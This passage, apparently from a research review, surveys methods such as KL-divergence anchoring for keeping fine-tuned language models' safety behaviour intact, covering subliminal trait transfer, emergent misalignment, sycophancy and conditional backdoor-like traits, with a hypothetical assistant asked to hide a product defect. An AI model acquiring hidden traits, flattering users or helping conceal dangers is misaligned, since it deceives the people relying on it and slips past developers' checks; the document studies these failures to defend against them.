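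They then trained the assistant on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether applied to these documents or to another model's training data. Ordinary training on that other data caused more forgetting than using no protection. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forces the model to learn the unfamiliar text, whereas the penalty only preserves its existing predictions.

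Only the Verilog experiment used a model with at least a billion weights, and it measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, not on refusals. In other experiments, small models already trained on very large amounts of text could not learn much without forgetting, even with the penalty. Their weights had little spare capacity, so the penalty conflicted with the new task, as it did in the linear example with three anchors.

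Other developers mix old or generated material directly into the training data, without a penalty. *Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) uses earlier versions of a model to write and refine practice inputs. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a base model reconstructs general instruction data like the data it was trained on, and the developer adds examples from a new field. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting the open model Nemotron 3 Super using a mix of its own outputs and some of its original post-training data. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) concludes from several studies that, when continuing to train a model on new text, mixing in 5–15% of older data consistently preserves general abilities, though the best share varies.

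### Why samples miss rare behaviour

When the reference model writes the anchors, the average penalty estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts. This divergence covers every text the reference model could write, but weights each by its probability. The developer computes the penalty on a finite sample, which may contain no rare texts.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the reference model's texts contains a request to hide a danger. A sample of 10,000 texts has about a 10% chance of including one. Common kinds of text appear hundreds of times, so the sample can preserve the model's behavior on them well but provide no information about the rare request.

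Marek and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which reproduces the model's own frequencies. Developers often use lower temperatures to get more coherent text, which removes rare material. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the second word's probability to about 0.01%.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes a related effect in base models trained further on text generated without a prompt. In favourable cases, benchmark scores rose while memorised passages became harder to extract word for word. A model may reproduce such a passage only after a particular opening, which random samples seldom contain. The models trained on the sampled words themselves, so a KL penalty might have preserved more.

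Repeated updates can make the problem worse if the developer draws each new sample from the latest version of the model. If each update reduced the share of sampled texts containing a certain kind of request by a fifth, only about 11% of the original share would remain after ten updates. Sampling from the original version every time avoids this.

The developer can also prompt a model to write the rare material directly, such as a thousand requests to conceal dangers. If the reference model refuses nearly all of them, refusals become common in that set. But the requests may not vary in the right ways. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a diverse set of generated tasks does not by itself establish that fine-tuning preserves earlier correct behaviour. The requests might name a thousand different products but all say openly that the aim is to deceive, whereas the manager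 at the heater company asks only for help rewording some test reports.

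## How anchoring on one kind of input can hold behaviour on another

The assistant would answer the manager's request with the same weights it uses for office letters, even if the anchor set contains nothing like that request. A penalty computed on letters therefore acts on weights that also affect refusals. The most striking evidence that this can matter comes from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, one model acquires another's traits by training on that model's outputs for unrelated inputs.

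In a typical experiment, the teacher is a language model with a hidden instruction telling it that it loves cats. The researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers, discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, and train a student on the rest. The student is a copy of the same model without the instruction. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. The model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of replies before training and in 91.1% after training on the teacher's numbers. After training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, the rate was 2.9%.

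If a model can acquire a trait by matching a teacher's outputs on number lists, it might also keep a trait it already has by matching the reference model's outputs on office letters.

### Reading digits without seeing any

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) shows the effect more clearly in a smaller experiment. The teacher and student networks started with the same random weights, and each had 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher then learned to read handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. Its three extra outputs changed too, because they depend on the same inner layers.

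The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three extra outputs without seeing any labels or the teacher's digit outputs. Over 100 runs, it still identified an average of 55% of digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues got 75% accuracy in a similar experiment, but 9.5% when the student started from different random weights. Training only the student's shared inner layers gave 73%. Training only the extra outputs' own weights gave 8.4%, the same as no training, so the ability passed through the shared weights.

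### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the student moves in the teacher's direction. It assumes both models start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss, L_T. The student then takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on inputs from any source. To first order, the student's step cannot increase L_T, and it lowers L_T whenever the teacher's step changed the outputs the student is matching.

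Zhang and Chen restate the core of the proof. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a matrix recording how fast each matched output changes with each weight at the starting point. For a small step,

teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ J Δ_T

If the student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

Δ_S ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ_T

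The overlap between the two weight changes is then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖²

This is a squared length times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The teacher's own step was Δ_T = −ε ∇L_T, where ε is its learning rate. The student's step therefore changes L_T by about

∇L_T · Δ_S ≈ −(η/ε) ‖J Δ_T‖²

which is zero or negative. With KL divergence in place of squared error, the Fisher matrix from the earlier analysis of small updates replaces JᵀJ, and the argument works in the same way.

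The choice of inputs affects the result only through J, so random noise is good enough if the teacher's change alters its outputs on that noise. The theorem gives no minimum for how far L_T falls, and it covers only the loss the teacher trained on, so the teacher's other behaviours may or may not transfer. It also does not strictly cover the cat experiment, where the teacher and student have the same weights and differ only by an instruction.

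### What this means for a distillation penalty

In output anchoring, the reference model is both the teacher and the student's starting point, so the penalty's gradient is zero at first. Suppose that training on the new task then changes the weights by Δ. Near the starting point, a gradient step on the penalty alone changes the weights by about −ηFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for the anchors. The overlap with the drift is

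(−ηFΔ) · Δ = −η Δᵀ F Δ

This is negative whenever the drift changes the model's outputs on the anchors to first order, so the penalty pulls the weights at least partly back towards their old values. If the drift leaves those outputs unchanged, the penalty does not pull the weights back.

Anchoring on one kind of input can protect behaviour on inputs far outside the anchor set. For example, training the assistant to follow instructions more literally might make its letters blunter and its refusals rarer by changing the same weights. A penalty on changes to the letters would then oppose both effects.

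However, the theorem's guarantee about the loss is of little help here. In subliminal learning, it means that the student gets better at whatever the teacher trained on. In output anchoring, the new task moved the weights, so the theorem guarantees that a step on the penalty makes the model slightly worse at that task, but it gives no such guarantee for refusals.

A pull towards the old weights can increase the change at a particular input. Suppose training has raised one weight by 1 and lowered another by 1, and the output on the manager's request depends equally on both. The two changes cancel, so that output stays the same. If the outputs on the anchors depend only on the first weight, the penalty might halve that weight's change to 0.5. The weights are now closer to their old values, but the output on the manager's request has fallen by 0.5.

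Something similar could happen with the heater company's assistant. An update might make it both more obedient and more cautious about legal trouble. If the caution adds unnecessary disclaimers to everyday letters but the obedience doesn't affect them, the penalty removes the caution and leaves the obedience.

How much the penalty protects therefore depends on how much of the relevant weight change affects outputs on the anchors. Zhang and Chen measured this in their experiment with swapped clothing labels. In their small fully connected network, the share of the relevant change that could be reconstructed from digit outputs was 0.11 in the estimate reported earlier, which used only 16 digit images. With all 5,000 images it was 0.45, close to the 41% of the swap that the student acquired. The transfer had therefore seemed unexpectedly large mostly because the sample was small. Both the share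 and the transfer fell in wider networks, which suggests that larger networks may keep the two tasks more separate.

### From one step to many

The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora checked whether the student's updates continued to favour digit reading. At each step, they compared the direction that would best match the extra outputs with the direction that would best improve digit reading. The two directions agreed slightly on 78% of steps. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.0075.

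They then removed the part of each update that improved digit reading, whenever there was one. Accuracy fell to 10%, so the small but persistent alignment between the updates and digit reading had produced the whole effect. Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that each update contains a part that always favours the teacher's task and other parts that act like noise, which they expect to average out over many steps. Their explanation assumes that the network's response to weight changes stays roughly constant during training.

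The altered students also matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as the ordinary students did. The two groups' loss curves looked the same, but only one group could read digits. Students can therefore match the teacher closely on the anchors and still behave very differently on other inputs, where their behaviour depends on the path that training takes.

The protection may also weaken as updates get larger. When Zhang and Chen trained the teacher at higher learning rates, so that its weights moved further, the student's digit accuracy first rose and then fell. Far from the starting point, many different weight changes can produce similar outputs on the matched inputs, and the student may end up with one that doesn't produce the trait.

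### Shared starting weights

The original experiments found little transfer between models that began from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model trained several times with different starting weights and data orders. Each teacher learned to favour an animal and then generated number lists for a student. The researchers counted a run as successful if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

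| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but they make the effect much stronger. Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between models of different sizes and designs. Conditions are most favourable under a distillation penalty, because the updated model starts as an exact copy of the reference model.

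Shared starting weights may explain why random inputs work well in some experiments and badly in others. Zhang and colleagues' student started from random weights, and its accuracy was about 2% when they used handwritten digits in place of photographs. With shared weights, Li and colleagues found that noise images transferred digit reading better than real digits did. When they varied the prompts given to a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, random numbers produced a 90.8% preference for cats, gibberish 63.1% and medical questions 34.3%. They argue that unstructured inputs activate more of a model's features than text about a single subject does. If so, adding random text to a set of office prompts might give a developer more protection, though nobody in these studies tried this with a distillation penalty.

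In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred distinct passages of ordinary text, each used many times, transferred about 90% as much of the preference as 20,000 did. The student continued each passage and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token by minimising KL(student ‖ teacher).

Much of this transfer was fairly direct. Even in unrelated text, words related to the teacher's animal were among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were for the original model. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. A trait can evidently leave small traces in a model's probabilities even where it never appears in the text. A distillation penalty on full distributions can detect these traces, which tests of the finished letters alone would miss.

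### The role of context and training method

Most language-model experiments on subliminal learning use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, so the result does not hold for every model. Still, spillover measured with LoRA may overstate what developers would get when they train all the weights.

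Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. They trained students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers about their favourite animal when tested with the same system prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's own system prompt.

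In another test, the researchers switched off the trained addition only where the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt. This removed most of the effect. The training had attached the preference to text that appeared in every example.

At the heater company, the manager's request would arrive under the same system prompt as the everyday letters, so any behaviour that anchoring preserves through that prompt might also hold for the request. This protection might not carry over if the company later changed the prompt or used the model in another product.

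### Is the trait a single direction?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's hidden instruction acted much like a steering vector, and that the student learned a similar one. When they reset the student's activations along the direction of that vector to their original values, over half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. The trait generally did not transfer for animals whose vector did not change the original model's answers.

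This account would explain spillover. A shift that applies to all text affects both number lists and questions about animals, so a penalty on either would resist it. If an office update made the assistant less honest through such a general shift, the change might be detectable on everyday prompts alone.

Other results complicate the account. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared teachers that had a steering vector with teachers that had a hidden instruction. Students of the steered teachers imitated the vector, but students of the instructed teachers did not, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They conclude that accidental connections between numbers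 and animals inside the model play a key role. A developer could not easily predict such connections from the anchor inputs.

A behaviour that appears only under certain conditions is harder still. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces a method for finding and blocking subliminal traits without knowing what they are, but the method assumes the trait shows consistently across tasks. The paper leaves conditional traits, such as hidden backdoors, to future work. The assistant's refusal to hide a fatal defect resembles a conditional trait, since ordinary meeting summaries don't call for it.

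### Using a penalty to stop trait transfer

These experiments trained models to match a teacher that had a trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to output anchoring. They trained students on a biased teacher's outputs and added a distillation penalty for diverging from the original model. They used the new training examples as anchors, so any effect on the model's favourite animal was spillover to inputs the penalty did not cover.

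The penalty kept its full weight for the first of three passes through the data, then decreased steadily to zero. The researchers call this liminal training. They tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and measured how likely each was to begin an answer about its favourite animal with the teacher's choice. The table shows average changes from the original model, in percentage points.

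| Training | Preference, after number lists | Preference, after maths solutions | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| biased teacher, no penalty | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| biased teacher, with penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

The penalty removed most of the transfer with little loss in performance on average, though Llama-3-8B gained 7 points less in maths. It also worked for a different trait. Students trained with the penalty on maths solutions written in French still answered English questions in English.

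Applying the penalty early worked better than applying it late. When the researchers instead kept λ constant within each run and lowered it from a high value between runs, maths accuracy recovered before the animal preference grew, so over a range of values the model learned most of the maths but little of the preference.

Kitkana and Arora tried liminal training on the digit network and got a much weaker result, with accuracy falling only from 55% to 49%. The penalty slowed the student's learning of digits during the first pass, but learning sped up again as the penalty faded. In this network, the penalty holds in place the same three outputs that the student must change to match the teacher, so it mostly hinders the whole task. In the maths experiment, by contrast, a model can learn to solve problems without acquiring a preference for dragons.

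Delay could also explain part of Yanagisawa and colleagues' result, because their measure averages the preference over all of training. A trait that appears late therefore scores lower than one that appears early, even if both end at the same level.

The trait also entered through the same examples that served as anchors, so the pressure towards it and the penalty against it acted on the same outputs. This makes the test favourable to the penalty. The penalty would put up much less resistance to an update that changed refusals without similarly affecting the outputs on the anchors.

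### KL divergence on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

Other research suggests that new-task inputs may reveal more about old behaviour than one would expect. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of training a model on a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

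To find out why, the researchers built a small experiment they could repeat many times. They first trained a network to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. For an even digit, any even answer counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They then trained it further on digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

The KL divergence between the original and updated models, measured on the digit images, predicted forgetting very well. A single curve fitted both training methods with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This was the divergence with the original model first, and reversing the order gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved gave an R² of at most 0.58, and changes in internal activations at most 0.55. In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting less well, with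 an R² of 0.71.

The researchers also tested the prediction directly by working out which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence from the original network and using them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the advantage does not come from reinforcement learning itself.

The choice of labels can affect how far a fully correct model diverges from the original. Suppose the original network, shown an even digit, assigns 10% probability to "0", 30% to "8" and 60% to odd digits. The nearest fully correct answer keeps the ratio between the two even digits, giving 25% to "0" and 75% to "8". Its divergence from the original, computed with the updated model first, is ln(1/0.4), about 0.92 nats. Always answering "0" is also fully correct, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), about 2.30 nats.

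Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution nearer to the starting model because it trains on answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under certain conditions, it converges to the successful solution that diverges least from the starting model. The theorem covers only the distance on the new task. They observed the link between that distance and forgetting but did not prove it, and they say they cannot explain the mechanism.

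This is encouraging for output anchoring, because a penalty on the new task's inputs directly limits the divergence that predicted forgetting. But Shenfeld and colleagues found the correlation without such a penalty. Once training minimises the divergence on chosen inputs, the model may change in ways that do not show up on those inputs, which could weaken the correlation. In the earlier three-weight example, holding the anchors fixed made the change on an uncovered input larger.

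### Competing explanations and later tests

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They then tested each model on the other tasks, mathematics problems and two safety datasets.

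They attribute the advantage to the model's training on its own current answers. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made little difference, except with Llama models trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because a model that already stays close to its starting point has little need for a penalty. It also suggests that developers can sometimes get most of the benefit through their choice of training data. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the original model was not enough, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

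Chen and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which old knowledge and the new task are two separate humps of a probability distribution. Supervised fine-tuning moves probability out of the old hump to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning can shift the new hump into place and leave the old one almost untouched. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of this result, in which the pressure on the old hump is exponentially small if the humps are far apart. If refusals are similarly separate from office work, reinforcement learning on office work might leave them alone even without a penalty. The same separation would make a penalty on office work less useful if something else did put pressure on refusals.

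Two other studies from 2026 support parts of this picture and question others. In *Simple Recipe Works*, robot-control models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting, but forgot severely when the researchers switched to supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by examining the internal circuits behind its earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and the divergence between outputs did not fully predict forgetting.

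*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most forgetting to training tokens where the model is confident of one answer and the sample answer contradicts it. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows theoretically, for a simple classifier, that even correct sample answers can cause forgetting if the model also learns their style. Both explanations are compatible with a link between KL divergence and forgetting, but they attribute forgetting to what the new data contradict or add.

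What researchers can prove concerns the old task's inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on how much an old task's average reward can fall. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard inequalities it uses give

fall in average reward ≤ √(½ × H × D)

where H is the number of tokens in an answer and D is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old task's prompts. If D is 0.001 nats and answers are 200 tokens long, the reward can fall by at most √0.1, or about 0.32. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise bases its method on the divergence on old prompts. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses Shenfeld and colleagues' relation in its theory but lists it as an assumption.

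### From capabilities to values

None of these studies measured whether a model kept refusing in rare, serious situations. Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models on common sense, general knowledge, following instructions, programming and truthfulness. Chen and colleagues came closer by including two safety datasets, and their models lost little on average after reinforcement learning. But an average over several tasks can hide a change in one of them, and the requests that safety researchers collect are usually easier to recognise as harmful than a request to reword some test reports.

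The size of a change probably predicts its effect on capabilities better than its effect on values. Programming depends on many parts of a network working together, so a large disturbance in almost any direction will damage it. But a change can either strengthen or weaken a tendency to refuse. A developer who knows only that an update changed the model's letters by 0.05 nats cannot tell whether the assistant has become more or less willing to hide a defect.

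Size is still somewhat informative, since measures of refusal, truthfulness and power-seeking all moved less on average in Elcock and colleagues' experiments as the weight of the penalty increased. However, that average covers only behaviours that developers already know how to test, and a large change in one rare behaviour would barely affect it. Kitkana and Arora's experiments with student networks also show that a network can match the same outputs equally well with or without an ability that those outputs never test.

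The preference for nearby solutions protects a value only if some nearby solution preserves it. Suppose the heater company rewards its assistant for making every edit users ask for. Reinforcement learning would tend to find the assistant closest to the original among those that earn the full reward. That assistant might write its letters almost as before and still reword the test reports when the manager asks.

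## Anchoring safety behaviour while fine-tuning language models

The existing experiments closest to the heater company's problem are on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training chat models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives "I am bored" as an example of a remark that can prompt such an answer. Later researchers got stronger effects by training on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

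Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage behaviour that the new examples do not cover, which makes it a good test for output anchoring. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* points out that part of the damage may be ordinary forgetting of earlier safety training. If so, methods from continual learning should help.

### Anchoring on the harmful examples themselves

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of 5,400 harmful examples. One set contained insecure code, and the others contained subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They added a distillation penalty against the original model, with λ at 0.1, and computed it on the same examples.

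They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. To see whether the model had learned the narrow harmful task, they also asked 30 new questions from the training topic.

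| Training data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions: no penalty | With penalty | Misaligned answers on the training topic: no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

In a strong case of spillover, the penalty removed at least 90% of the misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even though none of those questions was an anchor. The share of incoherent answers also fell, from 11–23% to at most 2.3%, so incoherent answers did not replace misaligned ones. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave similar results. After training on legal advice, for example, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.83% to 5.83%.

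Misaligned answers on the training topic also fell, by between 31% and 62%, so some of the protection must have come from learning less of the harmful material. With insecure code, however, a smaller λ of 0.03 reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions to 0.54% while barely changing the rate on coding questions, which went from 51.60% to 50.23%. This did not happen with legal advice, where the same λ left the rate on unrelated questions at 18.38% and larger values sharply reduced both rates.

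The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others, who found that misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty. A company that regularly updates its assistant would need to apply it in every update.

All the figures in the table come from single training runs, and those for unrelated questions rest on only 24 test prompts. Kaczér and colleagues ran the legal setting twice and got rates of 2.21% and 2.96%. Variation of that size is much too small to explain a fall from 25%, but differences of a percentage point or less between methods mean little.

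### What the penalty kept the model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on harmless tasks. One was to simplify arithmetic expressions, and in three harder versions the symbols had new meanings. In the first, plus and times were swapped, so 4 + 2 equalled 8. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the three versions to 30%, 34% and 38%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at the original model's 0%, 1% and 0%. The penalty did not hurt accuracy when the symbols had their usual meanings.

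The loss formula alone would not predict a complete failure. Suppose the original model is almost certain that 4 + 2 is 6, while the training label is 8. For that one token, with the reference model first in the KL divergence, the loss is close to

−ln q − 0.1 · ln(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the current model gives to 8. This is lowest at q = 1/1.1, or about 91%. With the current model first, the best value is about 70% if the original model gave 8 one chance in a million. Either way, the model should have learned most of the new rule. Perhaps the program added the penalty up over a whole answer but averaged the ordinary loss over its tokens, which would make the penalty much stronger than the number 0.1 suggests. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, a λ of 0.5 still left about half of the drift. Developers probably can't carry a value of λ over from one paper to another.

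The other harmless tasks went better. The model learned to answer questions about passages in Faroese, scoring 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The original model scored zero on this task too, but presumably it didn't strongly favour contradictory answers, as it did for 4 + 2. When a smaller Qwen model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a weight of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a weight of 1. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hinder real tasks.

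A developer can reduce the penalty's interference with learning the task by constraining less of the output. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the penalty only to the probabilities of tokens related to safety, which preserved safety substantially better than penalising the whole vocabulary. A developer can also constrain selected internal features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) compared that approach with a KL penalty on six kinds of harmful data. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty usually reduced learning of the narrow task more. But in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, a different internal constraint, which penalised changes in the activations at every fifth layer, had almost no effect on misalignment.

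### Moving the protection to other prompts

The penalty on the harmful examples works against the answers that the developer is training the model to give. Kaczér and colleagues also tried leaving those examples unpenalized and mixing in ordinary requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the training data. They chose some of these at random from WildGuardMix, a large public collection. To choose better ones, they looked for answers to which a misaligned model assigns a much lower probability than an aligned model does.

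To do this, they first trained several models to be misaligned, never using the harmful dataset against which they would later test the defence. For each candidate answer, they computed the average loss per token under the original model and under the misaligned ones. The score was

(average loss under misaligned models − loss under original model) / (loss under original model + a small constant)

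If the original model's loss is 0.8 and the misaligned models average 1.2, the score is about 0.5. A high score means that misaligned models are less likely than the original to produce the answer, so training on it should counteract misalignment. Choosing training answers by this score is called selection by perplexity gap, because perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text.

Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals. Including them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed any reply with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near its start. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

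| Protection | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.01% | 25.29% | 19.75% | 26.25% |
| penalty on the harmful examples | 0.38% | 2.21% | 1.58% | 2.04% |
| random examples added | 0.58% | 2.33% | 4.42% | 1.38% |
| selected examples added | 0.30% | 0.79% | 1.48% | 1.26% |
| random requests, original model's own answers | 0.79% | 2.54% | 4.50% | 1.63% |

With all three kinds of added data, the model still learned at least 93% as much of the narrow harmful behaviour as it did without protection.

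The method in the last row is nearly the same as output anchoring. When a model trains on answers sampled from the reference model, its loss is on average the KL divergence, with the reference as the first argument, plus a constant. In effect, the general requests served as anchor inputs, though with one sampled answer each instead of full probabilities. They protected unrelated answers about as well as the penalty on the harmful examples did, except after medical training, and they still let the model learn the new task.

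The advantage of careful selection was less clear in the 32-billion-parameter model. With 5% added data, selected examples gave a lower rate than random ones for medical training (7.89% versus 11.33%), but higher rates for legal training (4.01% versus 3.21%) and security training (5.68% versus 5.26%). Raising the share of selected examples to 50% brought every rate below 0.5%.

The heater company would worry about filtering refusals out of the safety data, because it wants its model to keep refusing to hide defects. Refusals scored so highly because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. The eight test questions are all harmless, so they would not show whether the filter had made the model less likely to refuse.

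### A few hundred general examples

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested a distillation penalty whose anchors were separate from the new task. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and used about 300 general examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep it well behaved on everything else. They compared seven ways of using this kind of data.

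Adding the examples to the training data did not help and made the model's general answers slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour, but the model learned less of the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty computed on the same examples and from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The penalty probably did better because the sample answers came from outside the model, so training on them directly taught it to imitate someone else's answers. Marek and colleagues found the same contrast when they used another model's text to prevent forgetting. Azarbal and colleagues also found that mixing in a larger and more varied safety dataset protected the model better than the original examples had.

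### Protecting the topic of the update

Their second experiment involved sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the model always agreed.

Training made the model better at mathematics, but the model also began to confirm wrong answers. Azarbal and colleagues counted only cases where the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so ignorance could not explain the change. Sycophancy rose on questions about greatest common divisors and other mathematics, and to a lesser extent on questions about capital cities and medical advice.

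To prevent sycophancy, the researchers used protective examples in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. A KL penalty on these examples and a penalty on changes in internal activations both looked promising overall. The best single result came from removing the part of each update that conflicted with the protective examples. But results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers also compared protective examples on different topics, and only those about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on greatest common divisors.

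This result is discouraging for the heater company. Suppose an update rewards the assistant for making every edit that users request. The company might anchor the assistant on refusals to help with burglary or fraud, which are easy to collect. If the assistant behaves like Gemma, those anchors could preserve refusals on many subjects but still fail on requests that look like editing, such as the manager's request to reword the test reports. The update affects these requests most.

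### The coloured-points experiment

Azarbal and colleagues built a simpler test to study how protection spreads. They gave Gemma a point on a plane and a word, and it had to answer with a colour. The words came from seven categories of 15 words each: objects, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions, actions, foods and random strings. For most categories, the answer was orange on one side of a line and green on the other. For random strings, the colours were green and blue.

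The model first learned this rule perfectly, including for new points and for words it had not trained on. The researchers then trained it on nine positive-emotion words with changed colours, intending to leave the other categories alone. Accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero.

Next they repeated the update with one protective word added, such as a food, paired with 20 points and their original colours. The model in effect memorised that word as an exception. It got the word right but usually still gave wrong colours for other foods and for the remaining categories. Adding a single random string instead restored much of the lost accuracy on words outside the training data.

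Five protective words from one category raised accuracy on other words in that category and on some categories with no protective words. Objects, foods, actions and animals all produced this spillover once there were enough examples. Negative emotions were the hardest case, because adding them improved accuracy slowly even on other negative emotions and the benefit rarely spread to other categories.

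This is probably because several different rules fit the training data. With one protective word, the model can learn to use the new colours for everything except "pizza". With five foods, separate exceptions are harder to learn, and it may be easier to limit the new colours to positive emotions. Negative emotions resemble positive ones, so it is harder for the model to learn where the new rule should stop.

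The researchers mixed the protective examples into the training data instead of using a KL penalty. This probably matters less here than in the medical experiment, because the original model already gave every correct colour, so the labels and the reference outputs were nearly the same. The task's simple rule and clear categories are a larger limitation. A request to hide a defect, by contrast, could belong with editing, product safety or fraud, and a developer can't easily tell which of these the model treats as similar to it.

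### Choosing anchors that the update threatens

If protection depends on the relation between the anchors and the update, no fixed set will suit every update. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, developed a method called DualSelect that chooses safety examples during training. Each example pairs a harmful or sensitive request with a safe answer. The method computes the weight change that would best teach the new task and the weight change that would best preserve each safe answer. It then scores each safety example by

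current loss on the safe answer + constant × conflict

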